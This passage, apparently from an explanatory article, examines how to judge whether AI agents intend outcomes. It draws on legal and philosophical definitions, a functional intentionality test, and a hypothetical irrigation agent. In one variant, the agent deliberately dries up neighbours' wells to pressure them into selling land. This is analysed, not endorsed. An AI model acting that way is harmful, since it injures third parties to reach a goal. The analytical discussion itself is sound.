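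The test measures how much a system behaves like an agent with intentions in general, not whether it intended a particular outcome. The average can also hide important differences between systems. A system with no foresight that scores 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which is still level 3, although it would need quite different safeguards from one that plans ahead. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores as well, and acknowledge that nobody has validated the test yet.

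### Agents that don't plan

So far, the irrigation agent has predicted what its pumping will do, but many AI systems don't make such predictions. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A *model-free* system learns this by trial and error, without a model of the world that it could use to predict consequences. After training, it looks up the action that its policy assigns to the current situation.

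Ashton and Franklin argue that a system trained with rewards can intend an outcome even if it doesn't plan. They use a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the outcome stands in for wanting it. Training, which made the action more likely because it led to the outcome, stands in for the belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief". But Duff's definition doesn't mention planning, and ordinary people also count some habitual acts, such as using a turn signal, as intentional.

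Duff also proposed a test that depends less on belief, in which people intend an effect if they would see their action as a failure without it. Many model-free systems estimate how much reward they can still expect, so Ashton and Franklin suggest checking whether a system would be "disappointed" if an outcome didn't occur. Suppose a model-free irrigation agent estimates that it will receive a total reward of 9 when it starts the pump. If the crops fail, its estimate falls to −1, so by this test it intends the harvest. If the crops grow but the wells stay full, its estimate stays at 9, so it doesn't intend to dry up the wells.

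This could go wrong if dry wells and good harvests always occurred together in training. The agent might then have learned to treat dry wells as a sign that the pump is working, and its estimate would fall if the wells stayed full. To avoid mistaking a sign for an aim, we would have to change the wells while keeping the harvest the same.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can call a model-free agent's behaviour intentional only if we consider the agent together with the environment it trained in. They add that explaining its intent requires a model of the world, which somebody else has to supply. Without a model of its own, the agent doesn't foresee that the wells will run dry, so it can't obliquely intend this, however certain the result is. If anyone foresaw the harm, it was the developers or the farm.

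### What each approach would report

The table compares the approaches on the original irrigation agent, which does predict the effects of its pumping. It adds a third version, in which the farm's owner wants the neighbours' land. The agent has no use for more water, but it predicts that the neighbours will sell if their wells run dry, and the sale is worth 10 to it. If the wells were going to run dry anyway, not pumping would be worth 10 and pumping 9, so the agent would choose not to pump. It therefore intends to dry up the wells as a means to the sale.

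If the agent scores 4 each for purpose and temporal commitment on the Functional Intentionality Test, and 3 for everything else, its average is 3.4.

| Approach | Wells run dry as a side effect | Cellars dry out as a side effect | Wells run dry as a means to the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of "intentionally" | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes |
| Direct intent | No | No | Yes |
| Direct or oblique intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
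| Intent of the design | No | No | Only if the developers built it for this |
| Gervais and Nay, in tort law | Probably yes | Question doesn't arise | Probably yes |
| Functional Intentionality Test | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Separate measures | Not aimed at, foreseen, breaks a norm | Not aimed at, foreseen, breaks no norm | Aimed at, foreseen, breaks a norm |

The first row assumes that people judge the agent as they would a human. The tort law entries follow a rule that Gervais and Nay describe, under which someone who is substantially certain that harm will follow can count as intending it. The neighbours would sue the people behind the agent, not the agent itself.

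Only the last row distinguishes all three versions, and we can use it to work out most of what is in the first three rows. Its first entry is direct intent, and its second shows whether there is oblique intent. People call an outcome intentional roughly when the agent either aimed at it, or foresaw it and brought it about by breaking a norm. But if we know only that people call an outcome intentional, we can't tell whether the agent aimed at it.

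People can also distinguish such questions when asked them separately. Malle and Nelson describe a study in which 72 students read about Joan, who plans to annoy a colleague by phoning him at home at six in the morning. In one version she calls him, and in the other she dials her mother's number, but a switchboard fault connects her to the colleague. The students blamed her about equally for her plan in both versions (5.3 and 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 7), but they blamed her far more for the call when she meant to make it (5.7) than when she did not (1.5).

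Using three separate measures has drawbacks too. Somebody has to decide which norms count, and the story about the Nazi law shows that breaking a norm can be right. The measures also leave out things that affect people's judgments, such as luck and whether the agent minds the harm. And neighbours who ask whether the agent meant to dry up their wells may find a list of measurements evasive. The farm can avoid the word "intentionally" and tell them in ordinary words that the agent knew the wells would run dry and pumped anyway, but was trying to water the crops.
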